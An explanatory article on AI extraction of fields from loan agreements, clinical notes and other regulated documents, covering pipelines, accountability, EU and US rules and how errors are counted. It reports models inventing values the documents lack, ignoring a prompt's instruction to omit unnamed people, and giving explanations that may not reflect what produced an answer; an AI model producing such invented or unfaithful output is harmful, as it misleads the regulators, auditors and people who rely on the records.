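# AI data extraction under audit and regulation

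## What AI data extraction does and who answers for its errors

AI data extraction uses AI models to turn the content of documents into named fields with values. A field is one item to fill in for each document, such as the maturity date of a loan. The source document is the original text, scan or record that the value comes from. Banks extract terms from loan agreements, drug companies extract symptoms and dates from reports of side effects, and hospitals fill research databases from doctors' notes. Clerks, nurses and junior lawyers used to do nearly all of this by hand, and they still do much of it.

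People who use the database to prepare regulatory reports, accounts and safety analyses rarely check the original documents, so a wrong value can end up in a published figure. Many errors, such as a misspelt street in a borrower's address, do little harm. A field is critical if an error in it could change a regulated decision or a reported figure, or endanger someone, as is often the case for a loan's maturity date.

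### One loan agreement, from scan to record

A signed loan agreement that a bank holds as a PDF is probably long. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a test of extraction from PDFs, used ten credit agreements that averaged 137 pages, with a list of only 13 fields to extract.

The file may contain only images of the pages, or it may also have a hidden layer of machine-readable text. This layer isn't guaranteed to match the printed page, though it looks like the safer starting point. In *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?*, the DAISY Consortium compared a model's transcription with such a layer, found systematic errors in the layer, and had to settle disagreements between the two by looking at the page.

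Next the system sorts the pages by type, because a loan agreement and an insurance certificate need different lists of fields. *Operationalizing Document AI* (Fehlis, Bengfort and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system in which a small classifier handles about 96% of pages and a larger model handles the rest, whose type is uncertain.

Optical character recognition (OCR) then turns the page images into text. Many OCR engines also give each word a position on the page and a confidence score, which estimates how likely the result is to be right. The software needs to preserve layout as well as spelling. If it flattens a repayment schedule from a table into a stream of words, it may be impossible to tell which amount belongs to which date. In *Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models*, Schubert and Bießmann (2026) paired six OCR engines with the same family of language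 models and tested them on 100 academic transcripts. The best engine kept the words of a line together and marked the cells of tables, and they concluded that this structure mattered at least as much as the language model's capability.

Some systems skip OCR and pass the page images to a multimodal model, which accepts pictures as well as text. *OCR or Not?* (2026) found that powerful multimodal models can do about as well without OCR on business documents. Fehlis and colleagues kept the OCR step, partly for cost and partly because word positions make it easier to show later where a value came from.

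The text and a prompt go to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce likely continuations. The prompt contains instructions and a schema, which lists the fields to extract and the type of value each one takes. For corporate debt, the fields might resemble those that *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) uses for bonds. These include the issuer, principal amount, currency, interest rate, maturity, ranking against other debts, and covenants, which are promises the borrower makes about its conduct or finances.

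A careful prompt also covers the case where the document doesn't contain the answer. Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Room to Report*, describe a legal review system in which the model must label every answer as exact, inferred or not found, and is told to choose "not found" rather than guess. The system splits long documents into overlapping parts, and another model call reconciles any conflicting answers, such as one from page 4 and another from page 90.

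The answer comes back as structured output, usually in JSON, a plain-text format that pairs names with values. Model providers can enforce the format by compiling the schema into a grammar and, at each step, letting the model pick only text that keeps the output valid. This ensures that the answer has the right format, but a correctly formatted maturity date can still be wrong. Enforcement may also reduce accuracy. When Ferguson and colleagues switched it on for GPT-5, a model since superseded, the share of credit-agreement fields that passed their scoring fell from 86.9% to 70.0%.

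The next step is normalisation, since a database needs one format for dates, currencies and units. Errors are easy to make here. Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig (2026), in *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses*, tested a system for the German central bank that keeps the raw and normalised values side by side. In their published example, the raw value "up to 10.000,00€" becomes "up to EUR 10.000". The normalised value still uses the German format for ten thousand, so software that expects English number formats would store it as ten.

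Automatic checks come next, and *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) sets out a sequence of them. The software searches the source text for an exact or approximate match to the value, and for a label such as "Total:" beside it. It then tests the value's format and range. Finally, it checks fields against each other. Line items should add up to the subtotal, for example, and an invoice date should come before its due date. For the loan, the maturity date must fall after the signing date.

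Such checks catch some errors but miss others. Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, used a small open model to fill in trial records from German medical notes. For one patient, the correct diagnosis date was 1 December 2019, but the model returned 12-19-2019. A format check would catch this error because the database required day-month-year dates. For another patient, the model returned 15 January 2020 instead of 4 November 2020. Both dates are valid, so someone would have to go back to the notes to tell which is right.

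Whatever passes goes into the database as a record. In a well-built system, the record also includes the evidence span, the exact passage or page region that supports the value. The system also starts an audit trail, a time-stamped record of who or what created, changed or approved the value. Software by Hübers and colleagues searches the document for each passage that the model quotes, and highlights the passage on the page only if it finds it. The answer counts as a proposal until a lawyer has reviewed it.

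### What language models changed

Older systems were harder to set up. OCR only transcribes text, so engineers had to write templates and rules for finding each field and revise them whenever a form changed, as Choi, Paul and Singh (2026) point out in *CARLAR Influence*. Other systems were trained on documents in which people had marked the relevant passages by hand, and every new kind of field required more marking. Language models can extract data from an unfamiliar layout given only a description of the fields.

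Hamotskyi and colleagues compared two language models with an older system that relies on hand-marking. The language models did better overall, and clearly better on wordy items such as repayment terms, but the older system did better on currency, principal amount and type of instrument.

Language models added a new kind of error, the hallucination, which is a fluent, plausible value that the document does not contain. An omission is the opposite error, where the system fails to return a value that the document does contain. Ferguson and colleagues score the two separately because an omission loses true information and a hallucination adds false information. Hallucinations are usually harder to spot, since an empty field at least shows that something may be missing.

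Some errors occur when the system reads the page. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) tested how 15 systems transcribed page images in which some words had scrambled letters ("sdanartd" for "standard"). Traditional OCR never restored the normal spelling. Among models with a language component, the share of scrambled words restored ranged from zero for Gemini-3-Flash to 58.63% for olmOCR-2-7B. The frequency of this error therefore depends heavily on the model, and a buyer can test for it. The test used ordinary web prose, so it is only indirect evidence about amounts and dates.

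Missing information can also lead to errors. *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (2025) reports that every model it tested scored zero on two water-flow fields that the documents consistently lacked, and attributes this to the models filling in plausible values. In *Here’s everything that goes wrong when AI does text extraction*, OpenSanctions, which maintains a sanctions database, gives an example in which the model made up a person's birth date, birthplace and a family relationship. In another case, the model created an entry for an unnamed suspect, although the prompt told it to leave such people out.

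Hallucinations are most awkward when they pass the checks meant to catch errors. A cheque gives its amount twice, in figures and in words, and a mismatch can signal fraud or error. Choi and colleagues, who work at the bank BNY, took 243 cheques whose two recorded amounts differed, about half of them because one entry was blank. When they blacked out the figures, GPT-4.1 still returned two matching amounts for 73.7% of the cheques. The test was artificial, the model is now old, and matching amounts do not prove that the model copied one from the other. But a consistency check is weak protection if a system tends to return matching values even when the document does not contain them.

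### Who answers for the record

In regulated work, a person or an organisation, not the software, is responsible for errors in AI data extraction. Four examples show how that responsibility is assigned.

Companies that sell medicines must collect and assess reports of adverse events, meaning any untoward medical occurrence after someone takes a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. According to *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, the details are often in free text such as clinical notes, discharge summaries and the narratives of the reports themselves. A model can extract the drug, the reaction and the dates, but the company still answers to the regulator for the report. CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), guidance from an international council on medical research and drug safety, cites the World Health Organization's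 principle that institutions must take responsibility for decisions made by the algorithms they use, even if nobody can explain in detail how the algorithm produced its result.

In clinical trials, the investigator and the sponsor split responsibility for the data. The investigator, who is responsible for the trial at one site, reports each participant's data on a case report form to the sponsor, the organisation behind the trial. If the sponsor supplies the extraction software, it must make sure the software meets the requirements for computerised systems. Bregnhoj, in a presentation published by the European Medicines Agency, adds that the sponsor should review whether the hospital's own record systems are fit for the trial. An error in a form can therefore raise questions for both parties.

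A bank answers to its supervisor and auditors for the figures it reports from loan files, no matter which supplier's model produced the underlying values. In legal document review, such as before a company takeover, the lawyer is responsible. The system that Hübers and colleagues describe suggests facts and supporting passages, while the lawyers remain responsible for the legal assessment, the risk ratings and the final wording.

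A supplier still has duties. Under Singapore's principles for AI medical devices, which CIOMS reproduces, developers are responsible for designing the algorithm properly, and the organisation that uses it is responsible for the decision to use it and for the clinical outcome.

### Acceptable error, traceability and explanation

Whoever answers for a record has to be able to defend it. The demands on extracted data come under three headings.

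Acceptable error is how often the system may be wrong. The field error rate is the share of extracted fields whose value is wrong, missing or invented. To measure it, testers compare the output with a reference standard, which is the values they treat as correct. That standard can contain mistakes. When Nachbar and colleagues had an expert verify the values hospital staff had entered for the test patients, about 7.5% needed correction. An acceptance criterion is the performance a system must reach before an organisation may use it, and the organisation must set this criterion before testing. CIOMS's definition of validity includes such limits, set in advance.

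Traceability is the ability to follow a recorded value back to its place in the source document and through every later change. Evidence spans show where the value came from. *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), for example, requires a verbatim passage from the contract beside each of 26 fields. Audit trails record the later changes. CIOMS also applies the term to the data and processes behind a model and its output, but good documentation of those would not by itself show an auditor which clause a maturity date came from.

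An explanation is any account of why the system gave a value, whether the model wrote it before or after the answer. In the central bank's case, the model accepts a principal amount of "up to EUR 10.000" and explains that the phrase only caps the size of the issue. A stated reason like this is harder to verify than a quotation, which a reviewer can compare with the page, because the reason may be sensible and still have played no part in producing the answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the answer. The question of faithfulness is most pressing for reasoning traces, meaning the text a model writes before its answer, or the summary of that text shown to the user. A persuasive explanation could also encourage over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong.

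### A worked example: 10,000 loan agreements

In a hypothetical example of these demands, a bank uses a model to extract 20 fields from each of 10,000 company loan agreements. Three of the fields are critical: the principal amount, the interest rate and the maturity date. The model gets 1% of fields wrong, but the bank's error limits are 0.5% for all fields together and 0.1% for the critical ones.

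| | All fields | Critical fields |
|---|---|---|
| Fields per agreement | 20 | 3 |
| Values in 10,000 agreements | 200,000 | 30,000 |
| Wrong values at a 1% error rate | 2,000 | 300 |
| The bank's limit | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Wrong values within the limit | 1,000 | 30 |

The figure of 300 also assumes that the model errs as often on critical fields as on the others. On these numbers, the bank has twice as many errors as its general limit allows and ten times as many critical errors as its critical limit allows. To meet both limits, it must find and correct at least 270 wrong critical values and enough others to bring the total number of errors down to 1,000, without knowing in advance which of the 200,000 values are wrong.

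## Which rules apply to an AI extraction system

The bank in the loan example set its own error limits. Whether a regulator also has rules for the model depends on where the organisation operates and how it uses the data. The EU's AI Act treats extraction as a minor clerical task unless it feeds certain decisions about people. US bank regulators have left language models out of their guidance on models and expect each bank's general risk management to cover them. Draft EU rules for medicines manufacturing would keep language models out of any task that directly affects patients, products or data integrity.

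### The EU AI Act's exemption for narrow tasks

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. High-risk systems are legal but must meet extra requirements, including accuracy and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because its intended purpose appears in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and access to essential services, but only the uses it lists within those areas count as high-risk. Extracting totals from supplier invoices isn't on the list, so a company that does this doesn't need an exemption from the high-risk requirements.

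If the purpose is on the list, Article 6(3) still lets the provider exempt the system when it meets one of four conditions. The provider is, roughly, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market or into use. Legislators explained the conditions in recital 53, one of the introductory passages that give the reasons for an EU law (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu as *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*). Their first example is a system that "transforms unstructured data into structured data", which is very nearly a definition of extraction. They reasoned that such narrow tasks carry little risk and that doing them in a sensitive area doesn't add to it, since copying an applicant's date of birth into a database, for example, does not decide the application.

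The European Commission, the EU's executive, has since drafted guidance on how to apply the conditions, the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The examples below come from the recital and from this draft.

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Examples close to extraction |
|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Structuring data, sorting incoming documents, detecting duplicates |
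| It improves the result of a finished human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work, linking conclusions to the supporting records |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review | Comparing completed eligibility checks with earlier ones |
| It prepares for an assessment | Indexing, searching and linking files, translating documents |

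A system needs to meet only one of the four conditions to qualify for an exception, and the provider judges for itself whether it does. Under recital 53, the provider must document that judgement before the system goes on the market, show it to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission wants all four conditions read narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect people's rights. It also reads them in light of the general test in Article 6(3) that the system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

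The Commission's example of a visa office shows roughly which tasks are exempt. The office's system may scan each file, convert it to text, put the items in fixed folders such as "identity documents", and mark exact duplicates. It may not hide documents, label them "useful" or "less useful", or suggest whether the applicant is credible. The same distinction applies to the fields in an extraction schema. The model can fill in "monthly income" by copying a number, but "income stability: good, fair or poor" requires a judgement. Adding the second field takes only one more line in a language model's prompt, so a system could lose its exemption through a change its developers consider trivial.

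A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, health or reliability. Software that extracts data from payslips already processes personal data automatically, so it is profiling if it also evaluates the person. Recording someone's age or sex isn't necessarily profiling, in the Commission's view, but predicting whether they will repay a loan is.

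### Human review and linked systems

Under paragraphs 70 and 71 of the European Commission's draft, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. Putting a clerk between the model and the decision doesn't change that purpose, so it doesn't take the system out of the high-risk class. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. A provider can cite the reviewer's role only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory, or only improves work that a person has already finished.

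Splitting a system into modules doesn't avoid high-risk classification either. Under paragraph 75, AI systems that work together count as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. The combined system is high-risk if its purpose is on the Annex III list, even if one module would have qualified for an exemption on its own. Under paragraph 76, a procedural module linked to a high-risk system may still be exempt, but only if it is genuinely separable and its outputs don't materially influence the individual case.

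In lending, Annex III covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons, meaning people rather than companies. It doesn't cover a system that extracts interest rates and maturity dates from company loan agreements, even if the system also rates the company from its balance sheet. According to the Commission, this remains true when the company's owner backs the loan, because the company is the main beneficiary of the credit.

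The draft is less clear about small businesses. It counts sole traders as natural persons in their commercial activity, but in an example beneath that passage, a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. The two are hard to reconcile, and a bank that lends to sole traders probably shouldn't rely on the example alone.

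Suppose a lender uses the same extraction model on consumers' payslips and bank statements, and passes income and rent to an AI system that produces a credit score. The European Commission's *AI Act*, its public overview of the law, gives credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as an example of a high-risk use. The extraction step closely matches the wording of recital 53, but its output feeds the score, so under the draft guidelines the two steps form a single high-risk system. The combined system also profiles the applicant, which by itself rules out the exemption.

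This reading fits awkwardly with the recital. Structured data is nearly always used for something, and if using it in a decision is enough to lose the exemption, the recital's own example covers much less than it appears to, mostly filing, format conversion and data that people consult as background. The Commission worries that a provider could otherwise avoid the rules by splitting a scoring system into parts that each look harmless. That argument is persuasive for a package sold as a credit-scoring product. It is weaker for a general extraction tool that a lender buys separately, because classification depends on the purpose the tool's provider intended. From the applicant's side, though, the Commission has the better argument, because a model that reads a monthly income of 4,200 as 2,400 can lead a lender to refuse someone a loan, just as a bad scoring formula can.

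None of this is settled law. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. According to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December. Even a final version would not bind anyone. The Commission acknowledges in the chapter on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Secure Privacy still expects national authorities to start from the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them needs to have its reasons on file.

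Providers also have more time than the original Act allowed. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

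### US bank guidance that leaves language models out

US bank regulators start from model risk, the financial harm that can follow from decisions based on a model's output. From 2011, their main guidance on it was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

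SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that this is narrower than the 2011 definition. A forecast of loan losses clearly fits, but an extraction system might not, because a maturity date copied out of a contract is hardly an estimate. The agencies settled the question for language models in footnote 3, which excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) from the scope of the guidance.

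The agencies' stated reason is that these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving". They didn't say the risk is small. The same footnote adds that a bank's risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. A bank therefore has to decide how much testing and review an extraction system needs, and be able to defend that decision.

The guidance excludes generative AI models but still applies to other AI models, which could include older extraction systems trained on hand-marked documents, if those count as models at all. A bank that replaces such a system with a language model might therefore take its extraction work out of scope, even though the documents, the fields and the consequences of a wrong value stay the same.

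Extracted data can also come back into scope when it is used in a model that the guidance covers, such as a conventional credit risk model that takes maturity dates from loan files. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies list the quality of a model's inputs among the factors that determine its risk, and testing may include a critical assessment of data quality. The people who validate the credit model therefore have good reason to ask how often the extracted dates are wrong, even though no model risk guidance covers the extraction software.

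SR 26-2 is not binding. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they state that a bank won't face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) argues that banks are still obliged to deal with the risks of generative AI, even without specific guidance. It is an opinion article, but the wording of footnote 3 supports its argument.

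Regulators have since begun to fill the gap. In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the three agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI; they may not have issued it yet. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

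The most detailed federal document so far is a framework for examiners, which the OCC issued on 4 November 2026 with its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the new official name, following an executive order of September 2026, for what US law had called artificial intelligence, and it includes ordinary extraction software. The OCC says the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance already covers the rest. The framework's 16 components include testing, documentation and auditability, performance monitoring, and risks from outside suppliers.

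The OCC's framework describes what examiners may review and creates no new duties for banks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that examiners should adjust their work to the importance of each use and shouldn't treat AI as a separate category of risk. A bank may classify its uses by their potential consequences, the authority given to the system, and the degree of human oversight, all of which count for more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

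By the same logic, a model that writes maturity dates straight into a regulatory report should have tighter controls than one that suggests dates to a loan officer. The EU's draft guidelines give human review much less weight. A bank subject to both regimes could reasonably put a closely reviewed system in a low tier for its US examiners but still have to treat it as high-risk in the EU.

### The draft ban in medicines manufacturing

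Companies that make medicines in the EU follow rules called good manufacturing practice (GMP), which cover everything from equipment to paperwork. In July 2025 the European Commission and PIC/S, an international cooperation scheme for GMP inspectors, opened a consultation on a new annex about AI. Inspectors working with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had drafted the annex with PIC/S, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders consultation EudraLex Volume 4*.

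PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers AI in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It accepts only models that are static (they don't keep learning during use) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). It concludes that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". They may do non-critical work if qualified staff are always responsible for making sure the output is suitable.

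How much extraction this would rule out depends mostly on how "data integrity" is interpreted. A laboratory result that a model copies into the record supporting a batch's release is surely critical, but a list of publication dates from background reading probably isn't. Much factory paperwork exists to show that a product is safe and made as intended, so the ban would cover a large share of the extraction manufacturers might want to automate. It would not cover a manufacturer's reports of side effects, because the annex applies only to manufacturing.

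The text doesn't explain why it requires deterministic output, but its other requirements suggest a reason. A manufacturer must test a model against criteria fixed beforehand and then control every later change to it. A passing test result is easier to rely on if the model will later give the same output for the same document.

Variation in output is only a limited argument against language models in particular. A developer can freeze a language model and make it always pick the likeliest next word, which removes most of the variation, though often not all of it. Repeatability also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a deterministic system that misreads a handwritten 7 as a 1 will make the same error every time it reads that page. And a large enough evaluation can estimate how often a system errs even if its output varies. Hallucination is a better reason for caution, because an invented test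 result can look exactly like a real one.

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. EMA found some support in the responses for allowing generative AI, and it held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to collect expert evidence. The first day was open. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists a speaker from EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, to lead that day's session on how rules could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models. The drafting group reviewed the contributions in private on the second day.

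EMA's questions to the experts, published on the workshop's event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, show how far the discussion has moved from a flat ban. EMA asked how reliably guardrails (automatic controls around a model) can prevent, detect or contain hallucinations and fabricated data, and what evidence would prove it. It also asked how much human oversight a system with guardrails still needs, and how guardrails can stay effective when a supplier updates the underlying model. But EMA left a ban possible by asking whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

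EMA said in February 2026 that it expected a final document by the end of the year. Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* reports that the annex was still in progress on 25 November. Scilife, a software supplier to the industry, says the authorities have announced neither an effective date nor a transition period. The exclusion of language models is probably the part of the draft most likely to change, so a manufacturer making plans today can only guess whether it will stay.

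### Rules on the records apply anyway

An extraction system can fall outside all of these AI rules and still produce records that the law regulates. In medicines manufacturing, Annex 22 would only supplement Annex 11, which covers computerised systems in general. According to Scilife, the 2011 version of Annex 11 remains in force until a revision replaces it. It applies to a factory's systems whether they contain a language model or a spreadsheet. Annex 11 is being revised together with Chapter 4, which covers documentation. Staff at Roche, the Swiss drug company, told Pharmaceutical Online that they treat the two revisions and the new AI annex as parts of a whole, and that the departments that use the data, such as manufacturing and quality control, are responsible for it.

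The AI Act also leaves other EU law in place, including the rules on consumer protection, product safety and data protection. Data protection law still requires a lender to keep accurate personal data about its customers, even if its extraction tool qualifies for the Article 6(3) exemption. A US bank that misstates its loan maturities in a regulatory report can't defend the figure on the grounds that SR 26-2 excludes generative AI.

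## How extraction errors are counted and how often they occur

In the loan example, the bank's model got 1% of fields wrong. That figure means little until the bank decides what counts as an error, which fields to include, and which values to treat as correct. Testers make these choices differently, so the same output can get very different scores.

### Six kinds of error

| Error | Example from a loan agreement |
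|---|---|
| Wrong value | An amendment moved the maturity date to 2031, but the system returns the original date in 2029 |
| Missing value | The agreement states an interest rate, but the system leaves the field empty |
| Invented value | The system returns a guarantor whose name appears nowhere in the document |
| Right value, wrong entity | The agreement covers two loans, and the system records one loan's maturity date under the other |
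| Wrong unit or format | The principal is 25 million euros, but the database receives 25 |
| Value where the document is silent | The agreement names no governing law, and the system enters English law because the lender is in London |

Wrong values often come from elsewhere in the same document. In *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* (Simmons, Evans and colleagues, 2025), a model extracting data from public health studies sometimes gave an article's submission date as the study period. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test document for *ExtractBench Pro* in which a later amendment replaces an entire list of shareholdings, changing one holding from 181,170 to 164,865. A system that overlooks the amendment returns 181,170, which does appear in the document, so searching the source text for the value won't expose the mistake.

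Extraction can also put a correct value in the wrong record. *HUGO-CS* (2026) describes a database of experiments on cold spray, a way of coating surfaces with metal powder. In one case, the model should have grouped results with the same process settings, but it put strength and hardness measurements in separate records and reported twelve "experiments". Every number was real, but nobody could use the records to relate a material's strength to its hardness.

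People make format errors too. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) compared a model and a person extracting data from ultrasound reports. The person often read a three-dimensional measurement correctly but didn't split it across the three fields the database required.

The last row of the table is the hardest to classify, because the value may be a sensible deduction and even true. Fisher, Lakshmi and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a large language model clinical variable extraction pipeline*, used GPT-5 to extract the stage of lymphoedema, a chronic swelling, from clinical notes. Only 13 of the 100 notes they reviewed stated a stage. The model sometimes deduced one from the doctor's description of the limb. Reviewers found 16 such deductions in its summaries, all correct. In the final extraction step, it added a stage 11 times and got three wrong, although the prompt allowed it to answer that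 it was unsure. The researchers decided that the extra stages were worth the noise. That is defensible in research, but an auditor who looks for the sentence that states a deduced value won't find one, even when the value is correct. An organisation should therefore decide before testing whether a correct deduction counts as an error.

The way a prompt asks for data may encourage such answers. According to *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), giving a model a fixed list of fields to fill pushes it to complete every one, even when the document doesn't clearly contain the answer.

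Models seem to invent content less often than they choose or arrange real content badly. Of the 173 values that Simmons and colleagues checked, reviewers classed 37 as major errors and two as hallucinations. *HUGO-CS* likewise attributes many of its extra records to the model not following instructions.

### Field error rate, precision and recall

Suppose a loan agreement contains 18 of the 20 items that a bank wants. The system returns 17 values. Of these, 15 are correct, one is wrong, and one was invented for a field that should be empty. The system misses two values that the agreement contains.

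| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Field error rate | Wrong, missing and invented values ÷ fields checked | 4 ÷ 20 = 20% |
| Precision | Correct values returned ÷ all values returned | 15 ÷ 17 = 88% |
| Recall | Correct values returned ÷ all values in the document | 15 ÷ 18 = 83% |
| F1 | 2 × correct values ÷ (values returned + values in the document) | 30 ÷ 35 = 86% |

Precision falls when a system returns wrong or invented values, and recall falls when it misses correct ones. Neither figure is much use alone. For example, a system can get perfect precision by returning a single correct value and missing the rest. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

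A low F1 doesn't show what went wrong. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the test of the same name by Ferguson and colleagues, tested 14 systems on 370 business documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had to read each document and answer in a single pass, scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those of more than 50. Most failures on long documents were failures of recall, in which systems left out whole records rather than misreading them. Claude Opus 4.8, running as an agent that could go back to the document and write its own programs, scored 88.1% on the long documents. A bank that saw only the average score might try to make the model read more accurately when the problem was that it stopped before extracting every record.

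The way errors and fields are counted can also change an error rate by a factor of two or more, according to Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*. In the cancer study by Nachbar and colleagues, for example, the model failed to match the reference standard on 16.2% of the test values but gave a different specific value on only 8.6%. In most of the other mismatches, either the model or the reference standard had a value and the other had a blank or "unknown".

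Testers also need a rule for deciding when two values match. In *From API to Action*, Young, Fonseca and Poston (2026) had four models extract details of brain stimulation from 67 clinical trial records. The models named the same target region in only 48.6% of comparisons when the wording had to be identical, but in 97.0% when the meaning had to be the same. Ferguson and colleagues set a rule for each field. An identifier must match exactly, an amount may differ by 0.1%, and a name may take an equivalent form, such as "ABC Corp" for "ABC Corporation". Nachbar and colleagues also counted how many mismatched dates fell within 14 days of the reference. An error of that size may be harmless for a follow-up visit but would be serious in a loan's maturity date, so testers need a reason for using a loose rule.

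### How many documents contain an error

Whole-document accuracy is the share of documents in which every field is correct. It is usually much lower than accuracy per field. If 1% of fields are wrong and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 fields of an agreement are right is 0.99²⁰, or 0.818. Independent here means that an error in one field doesn't make an error in another more likely. About 18% of agreements, or some 1,820 of the bank's 10,000, would then contain at least one error. Even at the bank's general limit of 0.5% of fields, 9.5% of agreements would contain an error.

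Errors tend to cluster, because a single problem such as a faint scan or an overlooked amendment can cause errors in many fields at once. The bank's 2,000 wrong values could fill every field of 100 agreements and leave the other 9,900 without errors, or they could be spread over 2,000 agreements with one error each. A field error rate of 1% can therefore mean that anywhere from 1% to 20% of agreements contain errors. The calculation for independent errors gives a result near the top of that range.

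In *ExtractBench Pro*, missing the amendment to the shareholdings can make 308 of that document's 3,986 fields wrong. In another document, overlooking a cap on one table row makes 21 of 35 fields wrong, because many totals depend on that row. Claude Opus 5.5 reached an average F1 of 97.8% on the 25 documents with charts and maps, which have about 54 values each. It made no errors in 80% of those documents, compared with the roughly 30% expected if its errors were independent.

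When errors cluster in a few agreements, the bank has fewer agreements to correct, and a reviewer who finds one error has good reason to reread the rest of that agreement. But a small sample can easily miss the few bad agreements, and checking more fields in the same agreements adds less information than it seems to.

Errors can also cluster in one field across many documents. An early version of Fisher and colleagues' system was more than 90% accurate on nearly every field, but only 78% accurate on whether patients had used compressive wraps, because the model applied the wrong definition of a compressive wrap. An average over all fields would have hidden this, and any conclusion about the wraps would have been unreliable. The researchers found the problem by measuring each field separately and fixed it by rewriting the prompt and adding examples.

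### Mistakes in the reference standard

Each of these rates depends on a reference standard, and even a perfect standard only covers extraction errors. *Who labels best?*, a study of scan reports on blood clots in the lung, used the text of the finished report as the reference, not the patient's true condition, so a model that copied a radiologist's mistake would count as correct. This is the right test for an extraction system, but people who use the database should know that the measured rate excludes mistakes in the source documents.

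Reference standards are rarely perfect. In Nachbar and colleagues' radiation oncology study, 7.5% of staff entries needed correction. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B against the corrected reference standard for ten patients, with 61 fields each, and the model matched 83.8% of the values.

The researchers only spot-checked the routine data for the 90 patients whose notes they used to develop the prompts. They later looked at 24 records in which staff had left blank the date of a score for how well the patient copes with daily life. The notes contained the date in 23 cases. Checking the model's answers against the routine data alone would have counted an unsupported addition in nearly every case, when staff had simply missed the date. The model was also unreliable here, giving the right date in only 14 cases.

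Suppose a model gets 1% of fields wrong, and the reference gets 7.5% wrong for unrelated reasons. The two will disagree on about 8.4% of fields, so a tester who trusts the reference will report an error rate more than eight times the true one. The reported rate can also be too low, because a field counts as correct when the model and the staff both copy the same outdated maturity date. To check its 0.1% limit for critical fields, the bank would need reference values with an error rate far below 0.1%.

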